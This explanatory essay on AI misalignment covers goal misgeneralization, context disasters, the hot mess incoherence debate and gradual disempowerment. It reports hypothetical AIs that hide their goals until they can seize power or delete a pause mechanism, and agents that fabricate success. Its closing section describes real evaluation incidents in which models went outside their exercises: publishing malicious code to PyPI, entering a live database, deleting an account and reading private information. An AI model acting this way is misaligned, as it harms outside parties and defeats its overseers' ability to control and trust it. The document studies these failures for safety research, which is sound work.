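Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only by behaviour, so their definition could cover all three cases, even though the agent in the lock example had a faulty goal all along and the other two acquired one later. A perfect test of an agent's present goals would detect only the faulty objection to stealing.

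Carlsmith also mentions a failure that doesn't require a new kind of situation. The number of dangerous inputs an agent meets in use may far exceed the number of safe inputs testers can try, so very rare failures start to appear. Suppose an agent makes a terrible choice in one situation in a million. Testers who try 10,000 situations have about a 1% chance of seeing one. If the agent then meets 100 million situations, it will make about 100 terrible choices, and a single one on a dangerous input may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

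An agent could go wrong in countless harmless ways, and the argument so far doesn't explain why it would seize power instead. Carlsmith's explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with a very wide range of goals. Agents with quite different goals may therefore all have a reason to seize it.

This argument applies less to short-term goals. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants a cup of coffee within five minutes gains nothing by trying to become president. Similarly, taking over the world would be a slow and risky way for a research model to run one more experiment before the episode ends. Many unhidden wrong goals may be short-term too. But the easier power is to get, the less motive an agent needs to seek it. An office worker who could embezzle money in a dozen ways with no risk of punishment needs much less motive than one who has to get past auditors. If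 AI systems become far more capable than people, even a fairly weak or short-term motive might be enough to lead them to seek power.

### New options and new abilities

In the lock example, the same agent gets a new option, whereas in the religion example the agent itself changes. Carlsmith thinks changes in the agent are more dangerous, because a rise in capability could alter its psychology in deeper and less predictable ways. He compares giving a very kind person who isn't deceiving anyone a chance to kill you and take your money with giving them the same chance after a drug has greatly increased their intelligence. Most people would feel less sure about the second test.

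Carlsmith therefore wants developers to make a system more capable only where it has no dangerous options, study the improved version thoroughly, and only then put it in a position where it could do great harm. This advice is sensible but becomes harder to follow as systems improve, because a very capable system may have dangerous options almost anywhere people can run it.

He also thinks writers on AI risk have often made the problem look harder than it is. They imagine a "seed" AI whose goals must stay intact while it improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than any human. But if it would have to escape or seize resources to do this, it only needs to be safe enough not to try. Similarly, people developing an intelligence drug don't have to be trustworthy after taking it if others can trust them not to take it. If people do want AI systems to help build their successors, each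 generation only has to get the next one right.

Other writers worry more about jumps in ability. In 2022 the researcher Nate Soares used "sharp left turn" for a point at which a system's capabilities generalize to many new areas while its alignment does not. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay reviewing the dispute, also presents the opposing argument that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

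### Context disasters

The philosopher John Danaher summarized a common argument against AI catastrophe, which he called the safety test objection. It holds that people can make sure an AI poses no existential risk by testing it rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. *Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an earlier reply to this argument than Carlsmith's.

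The reply compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws support firm predictions about the next draws from the same barrel but guarantee nothing about a different one. Testing an AI while it is weak or confined is like drawing from one barrel, and running the same AI when it is stronger or free is like drawing from another. A context disaster happens when an AI reliably does good in the first context and harm in the second.

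Arbital accepts that the barrel example alone proves very little. By the same logic, nobody could have been certain that electrons would keep the same mass after 1 January 2017. Expecting a change requires specific reasons. One is the treacherous turn, in which the AI behaves well to deceive its programmers, but Arbital also gives two kinds of reason that don't involve deception.

The simpler one is "more options, more problems". Suppose an AI learns to produce smiles because smiles went along with good performance in training. At first it can make people smile only by doing useful work. Later it has other options. The numbers in this table are invented, with zero standing for a world in which nobody ran the AI:

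| Plan | When the AI can do it | Smiles | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | From the start | 0 | 0 |
| Do its assigned work well | From the start | 1,000 | +10 |
| Stretch people's faces into smiles with robot fingers | Later | 1 million | −100 |
| Turn all reachable matter into microscopic smiling faces | Much later | Astronomically many | Loss of everything |

The AI chooses the plan with the most smiles at every stage, so its goal never changes. Arbital expresses this with two functions, U for what the AI maximizes and V for what people value. Let Π₁ be the small set of plans available early on and Π₂ the larger set available later. A context disaster of this kind occurs when

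- the plan in Π₁ that is best according to U has an expected V above 0, and
- the plan in Π₂ that is best according to U has an expected V below 0.

Unlike the AI in a treacherous turn, this one does not yet know during the early period that its plan will turn out badly for people. If its programmers asked, it could truthfully say that its actions were good for them.

The table also shows why openness might save people. An AI that didn't hide its goal would start stretching faces as soon as it could, which would warn its programmers early that something was wrong with the goal. But they would get this warning only if the AI's options widened gradually, so that it found a harmful but survivable plan before an unsurvivable one. Whether that happens may be the most important question for the whole view. If capability and access grow in small steps, an open agent's first serious error will probably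 be recoverable.

Even then, the programmers have to draw the right lesson. They might block only the behaviour they saw and leave the goal behind it unchanged. A smarter version of the AI would then look for the closest alternative they hadn't blocked, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. In Arbital's story, the programmers stop the AI from tickling people, and it later realises that it could give people heroin instead. It also realises that the programmers would object, and behaves well until they can't stop it, so here too an attempt to correct an open agent produces a schemer.

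Having more plans to choose from can also magnify small errors in a goal. If an AI's goal only approximates what people value, the plan it scores highest tends to be one it overrates. Arbital calls this Goodhart's Curse. Suppose that all the available plans are equally good for people, and that the AI's score for each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve. On average, the AI will overrate the plan it picks by about 1.5 standard deviations if it has 10 plans to choose from, and by about 4.9 if it has a million. Because this error grows slowly, having more plans is disastrous only if the AI overrates a few of them enormously, as it does with the microscopic smiling faces.

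Arbital's remaining category is "revving into the red", where an AI goes wrong because it thinks harder. One example is an AI that weighs each possible outcome by its size times its probability, with no upper limit on size. Early on, it considers only ordinary possibilities and acts sensibly. Later it considers very unlikely theories in which its actions affect an unimaginably large universe, and these come to dominate its decisions. This is a problem for one idealised design, and it is unclear whether an agent built on a language model would have a similar one.

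Another of Arbital's examples seems easier to apply to real systems. In it, programmers install code that pauses an AI when it has a certain kind of bad thought, so that they can edit its goals. The code works well in every test. A more advanced version of the AI then notices that the code can only get in the way of its current goals, and deletes it. The AI hadn't been planning this during the tests, because it hadn't yet thought about what the code was for.

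According to Arbital, people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate their surprise at a context disaster as about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Arbital supports this with arguments and hypothetical examples, not experiments.

### The agent that cut down all its trees

Shah and colleagues did build a small working example. Their agent lives on a grid of 10 by 10 squares with up to 10 trees, and earns a point for each tree it cuts down. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase and no resets. New trees grow faster when more are still standing. If n trees are left, the chance that another appears at each step is

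r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

With nine trees standing, a new one appears about every 3.5 steps. The average wait rises to about 12 steps with one tree and to a million steps with none. The agent does best in the long run by cutting fewer trees when they are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut a tree, so its world was usually full of trees and any improvement in its cutting earned more reward. "Cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible" both fit this experience. The agent then learned to cut trees faster than they grew back, and it kept cutting even when only one to three were left. In most of the 256 copies of the world that the researchers ran at once, it cut down every tree.

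The agent then earned almost nothing for a long time. A few trees eventually grew back, and it learned to leave them alone. By the end it mostly cut trees when there were at least seven and held back when there were fewer. Its world usually had six to nine trees, and its reward had recovered.

The agent had this second chance only because of the 0.000001 in the formula. When Shah and colleagues changed that number to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and it never recovered. The reward was correct throughout and the agent hid nothing. The agent also kept learning, as the low-stakes argument requires, but with no trees left it had nothing to learn from.

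The agent's growing skill created the situation that exposed its wrong goal, so this example illustrates how a rise in capability can lead to an irreversible error. But the agent was a simple learner that had to experience deforestation to learn from it. A more capable agent might foresee the problem, and so might people watching the number of trees fall. The example shows that an agent that doesn't hide its goal can make an irreversible error while it is still learning, but it provides little evidence about how often a highly capable agent would do so.

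### Three imagined catastrophes

Shah and colleagues also describe three hypothetical cases to show how goal misgeneralization could lead to catastrophe. Two of them depend on deception.

The most abstract case compares two models. One does what its designers want. The other is deceptive, and therefore a schemer by definition. It has a different goal and takes into account that people may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both models behave identically in training, so training could produce either.

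The coding system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" also depends on concealment. If it hacked into other computers openly, its overseers would presumably shut it down after the first break-in, unless it was already too fast or too powerful to stop. Shah and colleagues don't explore that last possibility.

Only the scheduling assistant example doesn't require a scheming model, and the direct result of the assistant's lie is that its user might catch Covid at dinner. To reach a catastrophe, Shah and colleagues add many other powerful AI systems whose failures accumulate, rather than relying on one agent's irreversible error. These systems would all have learned their goals while certain conditions held, such as clean water being cheap or there being no major war. If one of those conditions changed, a few systems might fail, which would change the world further and make others fail.

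So none of the three cases describes a single open agent that causes a catastrophe with its first serious error. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, keeps only one of them, the deceptive model. This doesn't refute the view, since the paper was meant to show that goal misgeneralization is dangerous in general. But anyone who wants to defend the view has to rely on arguments like Carlsmith's and Arbital's instead.

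### Why a better-behaved model can be more dangerous

A wrong choice can also do more harm as an agent becomes more competent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to a limited group of partners, says that the model was, by almost every measure, the best-aligned Anthropic had released, but that it probably also posed a greater alignment-related risk than any before it.

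Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow the guide to more dangerous parts of the mountain, so they may be in more danger overall.

A more capable AI model can do more harm when something goes wrong, especially if it is very good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users wouldn't think of, so they find its work harder to check. And because it usually does well, people give it more access and watch it less closely. Anthropic noted in a risk report that people were using Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model.

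These changes can outweigh better behaviour. Suppose a new model is a tenth as likely as the old one to make a serious error at each opportunity. If people give it five times as many opportunities, and each error does ten times as much harm, the total expected harm is 0.1 × 5 × 10, or five times what it was.

Anthropic found no sign that the model's alignment had worsened. In tests of its choices alone, every version looked safer than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. There were a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, mostly with earlier versions. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. The company still urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

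This is good evidence that competence makes errors more harmful, because it comes from a system in real use, but it is much weaker evidence that the first serious error could be a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, although higher than for earlier models, and the incidents were far less severe than a catastrophe. They also may not have resulted from goal misgeneralization, since training may have rewarded some reckless shortcuts. But Anthropic warned that its current methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems. Newer models aren't guaranteed to be better aligned, either. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

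### Practising on other changes

Carlsmith partly answers his own worry by arguing that getting something right on the first try in a new situation isn't always difficult. He starts with a deliberately silly example in which developers can never train or test an AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They would still have little trouble making sure that the AI doesn't start worshipping the spaghetti monster when it first meets a Dolphins fan.

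An AI has no particular reason to worship spaghetti, but many goals would give it a reason to seek power. So Carlsmith adds a button that gives the AI more computing power, which would help it with almost any task. The developers train it to do its tasks without pressing the button. They also leave fans of a few other teams, such as the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, out of the training, and watch what the AI does when it first meets each group. If it never presses the button, they have good reason to think it won't press it with Dolphins fans either.

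A scheming agent that was waiting to meet Dolphins fans before misbehaving would pass every rehearsal. But if an agent isn't hiding its goal, developers can take its results at face value and use them to learn which changes break its good behaviour.

They could also rehearse safe versions of Carlsmith's other examples, such as giving an agent slightly more power than it has had before, or a new kind of lock, and seeing whether it still behaves well. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including decisions like these in training. In one example, the system meets a strong argument that its real goal is not to be a helpful and obedient assistant, and must say what it will prioritize. In another, it realizes that it could probably influence people to run the world in ways almost everyone would prefer, and must decide whether to do so.

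But the rehearsals in the football example are convincing because Dolphins fans are so much like Jets fans, whereas the change from safe to dangerous inputs may not resemble any change people can safely practise. An agent that turns down control of a simulated company might accept control of the world. Carlsmith also expects his list of possible failures to be incomplete, especially where a system has new superhuman abilities. He suspects that some element of "stepping into the unknown" will always remain.

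People could reduce this risk by learning to read what is going on inside AI systems. Traps that offer an agent a fake dangerous option could also help, especially if the agent isn't hiding its goal and so has no reason to wait for a better opportunity. But Carlsmith doubts that people could convincingly fake some options, such as ones that depend on technology nobody has invented yet.

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that developers who reach this point would already have AI systems that honestly follow instructions on safe inputs. If the developers can make research on the remaining problem a safe input, those systems could do much of it. He still considers scheming the hardest part of the task, but he said in the talk that he felt "most at sea" about how to handle the failures that don't involve it.

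Some of the difficulty applies to humans too. A person who gained the power to take over the world might be corrupted by it, or might change their values after thinking for longer. Carlsmith thinks behavioural testing might let people trust an AI system as much as they trust a human, but he doesn't think anyone should give a human that power either.

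## The view that harm comes from many smaller failures

Carlsmith and Arbital mainly warn about one decisive choice, such as an agent seizing power when it first gets the chance. Other researchers expect many failures, none of them decisive. Some of them predict accidents, in which capable agents make unpredictable mistakes and pursue no stable goal. Paul Christiano and others describe a slow deterioration, in which agents keep pursuing somewhat wrong goals while people lose track of what is happening.

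### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The accident version goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), an essay by the Anthropic researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherently they behave. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. These rankings were only opinions, so the next step was to measure AI systems directly.

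Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and compared the results. They split the model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose three agents each make four attempts to keep a tank of water at a set temperature. The numbers are invented.

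| Degrees too hot (+) or too cold (−) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3, +3, +3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| +1, +5, +1, +5 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The agents in the first two rows have equally large errors, but the first behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the second has the correct target on average and keeps missing it. The CoinRun agent was much more like the first, since it ran to the right in level after level.

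Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the goal that training rewarded, which is where goal misgeneralization would appear. The second is misspecification, the gap between the rewarded goal and the one the designers intended. Variance is separate from both parts. An agent that fails differently every time isn't competently pursuing some other goal, so it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

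### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems to fix, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

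In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same science question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. The same was true of software tasks with more actions. Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so having more time to think doesn't by itself explain the increase.

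The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, which means the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

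Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of one, but it didn't change bias. Averaging is easy when the output is an answer, but an agent that has already deleted a database can't average that action with nine others.

### What would follow for a takeover

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

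A takeover normally requires many actions that serve the same goal, and inconsistent failures are unlikely to provide them. Suppose agents fail 100,000 times a day, and each failure shifts the same small amount of money or computing power towards or away from one outcome. If the directions are random, most shifts cancel out, and the typical net movement is about 316 shifts, the square root of 100,000. If every failure serves the same goal, the net movement is 100,000 shifts.

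The damage from accidents doesn't cancel out in this way, because a second accident doesn't undo the harm from the first. A single accident could also be very severe if the agent controls something dangerous enough. But even a nuclear meltdown would be a serious incident, not a catastrophe as defined here. To be a catastrophe, an accident would have to involve something like weapons capable of destroying a society, or set off many further failures.

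Long agent runs sometimes fail like this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. An owner who had seen only a model's typical runs would therefore have had little warning of these failures.

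Hägele and colleagues recommend relatively more research on misspecified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route its designers didn't intend. If models become more consistent as they grow more capable, and more closely pursue what training rewarded, mistakes in the reward will account for a growing share of the remaining error.

### Does the measure say much about goals?

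The most detailed criticism is of the measure itself. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran invented sets of answers through the original code. Each set contains nine answers to a three-option question whose correct answer is A.

| The model's nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight A, one B | 1 |
| Four A, three B, two C | 0.997 |
| Three of each | 0.94 |
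| One A, eight B | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, slightly higher than a model that guesses at random. This is because the formula for multiple-choice questions treats the most common answer as the model's average behaviour. If that answer is correct, bias is almost zero, and the formula counts even a single slip as pure variance. This fits the definition, since the slip differs from the model's usual answer, but the score doesn't mean the model is erratic.

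The problem also affects comparisons between models. Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and gets each of the others wrong twice. Of its 60 wrong answers, 10 differ from its usual answer, so it scores 0.17. A stronger model always answers the first five correctly and gets each of the others wrong only once. It changes its answers half as often as the weak model, but it scores 1 because all its wrong answers differ from its usual ones.

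Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of incoherence to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models can be less coherent. It weakens the finding about longer reasoning less, because the longer and shorter attempts at a question were about equally accurate.

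*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different problem with that finding. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the available answers, while a longer chain could support more. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

Even a perfect measure of variance wouldn't show whether an agent has a stable goal. A student who badly wants to pass an exam may guess differently each time at a question that is too hard. In some games, the best strategy is to choose moves at random, so a player with a fixed goal would still vary its play. Bias doesn't show that an agent has a wrong goal either. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM points out that the smallest models in the imitation task consistently missed their target because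 they lacked the ability to reach it.

The benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal a misgeneralized goal. Exam questions and software repairs are probably close to what the tested models were trained to do, so they may show as little about the models' goals as CoinRun's original levels showed about its agent's goal.

The questions about disconnection are more likely to expose a wrong goal, and Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one of them on nearly every attempt. But a model with stable values might also vary its answer if a question is ambiguous or the choice doesn't matter to it. Graham and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations by using 175 short questions that either were high-stakes or had a clear answer. One was what a model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the much newer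 Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times and grouped the answers that a single agent could sincerely hold. The models averaged only 1.06 distinct positions per question. This suggests that recent models are steadier than the original experiments implied, though it doesn't prove that they have stable goals, since consistent answers may not lead to consistent actions.

### When a few failures are consistent

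RobertM also asks why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model's errors would be almost entirely incoherent, but the small consistent part might be what matters.

In the earlier example, suppose that only 5% of the 100,000 daily failures serve the same wrong goal. Those 5,000 failures all shift resources in one direction, while the other 95,000 mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net movement of about 308 shifts. The 5,000 therefore have about 16 times as much effect on where the money and computing power end up, even though nearly every failure an investigator looks at will be an accident.

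*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides some evidence, from runs of 20 to 200 steps, that a consistent minority of agents fabricate success instead of achieving it. Some runs that counted as successes also included irreversible, destructive actions, which an error score based only on task completion would miss.

In the discussion of the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the writer Gwern objected that an agent could harm people through sheer power without being especially consistent. An amoeba may behave far more coherently than a person, but people still kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, usually without noticing. Another commenter argued that companies select for both intelligence and coherence, because an agent that can't stick to a task is of little use to them.

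This is a good reply to the claim that incoherence makes powerful AI safe. But it doesn't show that powerful AI will pursue a single wrong goal, and most of the harm humans do to amoebas is itself accidental.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. One of them agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and, in reply to RobertM, said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The same researcher agreed that parts of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised versions use the term "error-incoherence", and in their updated summary the researchers describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

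Another author defended the main inference, arguing that a schemer would show up as bias because it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. If bias is tiny, the argument goes, any wrong goal the model pursues probably won't be the same across copies or over time, which is safer. The author also expects trends measured in small models to predict the errors of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do. But low bias on a benchmark can't rule out a schemer that behaves well in every test.

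### From accidents to breakdown

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, proposes a way to find out how many apparently incoherent failures come from a wrong goal. Its author accepts the finding about longer reasoning but suspects that most agents lose track of an instruction they read much earlier. The post suggests testing this by repeating the instruction just before the harmful action. Other agents may never have looked for information that would have revealed the danger, so researchers could prompt them to check first. Only failures that persist after both changes would point to a fault in the agent's values.

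The author expected few to survive but had not run the test. The Vending-Bench results are slight evidence against the first explanation, because the models' breakdowns were not clearly related to how full their working memory was.

The same post argues that accidents could threaten a society even if none of them is large. In this scenario, companies under commercial pressure put unreliable agents into everything, outages and mistakes multiply, and people spend so much effort coping that they can no longer solve larger problems. The author cites outages at Amazon's cloud service after the company encouraged its developers to use an AI coding tool. Amazon recovered from those outages, and the post doesn't estimate how many such failures a society could withstand. People usually notice an outage at once, which makes it easier to correct than a gradual loss of control in which nothing obviously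 breaks.

### A thousand tiny pieces

Christiano described this possibility in the 2021 essay that introduced the low-stakes setting. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. No single decision matters much in that world, but he wrote that the situation can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

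Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage its suppliers. Over several years, the system makes 10,000 small changes to contracts, all recorded in a log that anyone can read. Each change slightly raises the company's measured profits but removes 0.01% of the managers' remaining ability to run the business without the system. No reviewer would have a good reason to reject any single change, but after all 10,000, the managers have lost about 63% of that ability.

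Correction fails here because the reviewers can see the agent's decisions but can't judge them correctly. The low-stakes bound depends on a training objective that scores decisions correctly, but these reviewers would score the harmful changes as good, so retraining would strengthen the behaviour that causes the problem. Shorter delays wouldn't help, and an agent that answered every question honestly would help only if somebody knew which questions to ask.

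In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects this difficulty to grow as AI systems run more factories, investment firms and data centres. The less people understand about a field, the more they have to train systems on measured results instead of judging the systems' decisions. AI systems also end up doing most of the monitoring, because people are too slow to follow what other AI systems are doing. Well-behaved systems could keep badly behaved ones in check, so Christiano doesn't consider this arrangement bad in itself, but it means people depend on the monitors having the right goals too.

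People who notice that something is wrong may have no good alternative. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared the situation to having ten bad employees for every human. If AI systems do most of the world's work far more efficiently than people, no company or country can easily stop using them on its own. By the time everyone agrees that things are going badly, the systems may also control whatever people would need to replace them.

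In the interview, Christiano's default picture is that the world will "gradually drift off the rails". He compares humanity to a very rich person who still has money and authority on paper and keeps giving orders to subordinates. The orders never seem to have any effect, and the rich person can't find out why or who is responsible.

None of this requires an agent to hide its goal, but in practice the slow version may come to involve concealment. Like Carlsmith, Christiano warns that penalising small failures may only teach AI systems not to get caught. Such a system might hold back until it can do something too large to correct. By contrast, a system whose only goal is to control its own computer for 30 seconds will cause small, local failures that give people valuable evidence, provided they don't respond by just training the behaviour away. Christiano called the conclusions of this talk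 speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of percent.

### Would people let it happen?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar loss of human influence over the economy, culture and politics, which could happen without a sudden advance in AI or hostile systems. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and they need these less as AI does more of the work. A misgeneralized goal could speed up this decline, but the decline might happen without one. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence that wrong goals are dangerous than that handing over so much work is.

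Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that societies rarely decline so quietly and that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand new policies, often before a technology has had its full effect. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause some of the most serious disruption.

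Christiano told Filan that he expects a gradual drift because he doesn't expect people to push back very hard, and that if they did, the result might look more like violent conflict. By then AI systems might be running most of the militaries that matter. Resistance would therefore help most while people can still do without the systems they object to, but at that stage the harm may still look like a series of small improvements.

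## Does testing before release find a wrong goal that nobody is hiding?

People can resist or retrain a harmful AI system only once they know something is wrong with it. The best time to find out is before release, and on the optimistic view, an agent that isn't hiding its goal should have revealed it by then. In 2026 several of Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems during evaluations, and the company had to ask why its earlier tests hadn't shown the risk.

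Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the most detailed account, covers four incidents. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. If that is right, the earlier tests failed for some reason other than a model planning around them.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by the same outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The prompts did not specify which systems the models could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on released versions. Each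 run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. Early in the run it reached the real internet and decided to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It spent most of its time trying to gain the means to publish there. Fifteen outside systems then installed the code. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One system leaked login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

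An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, tested at length whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then attacked neighbouring machines, which it took for other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

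Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the right target, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the real company's user records and deleted an account. That company was also attacked in three other runs of the same exercise.

In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside machine that it thought was part of the exercise, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

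Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Such incidents were therefore very rare, but dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

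### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing to try to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

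The bias was clearest in Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time and had usually treated the outputs as part of a simulation. For example, when the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors.

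The bias also grew during the run. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. Fewer than 200 actions later, it acknowledged this in only about 15%, even though it was still collecting evidence that the systems were real.

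To study recklessness, Anthropic re-ran the model from just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, about as often as it had without the added signs. It abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

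Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it.

The other models responded better to some kinds of evidence. When asked, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in 89% of answers, but in 75% of answers it also claimed to have permission to attack. Further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

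The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when it was told that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

It is less certain that the models' reasoning was sincere. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal state also showed weak signs of doubts it hadn't expressed. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and describes the internal-state readings as inconclusive.

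### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic's audits before release found milder versions of both faults but did not reveal misalignment this severe. For example, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical in a simulated business, then talked itself into doing it.

They had also never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This combination matters because a model that attacks everything in a closed simulation harms nobody, and a model with a solvable task has less reason to look beyond its target. In ordinary tests, a model with the goal "solve the exercise" can therefore behave the same as one with the goal "solve the exercise without harming outsiders". In these incidents, equipment faults exposed the difference. The faults were like moving the coin in CoinRun, except that nobody had planned them and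 real companies were affected.

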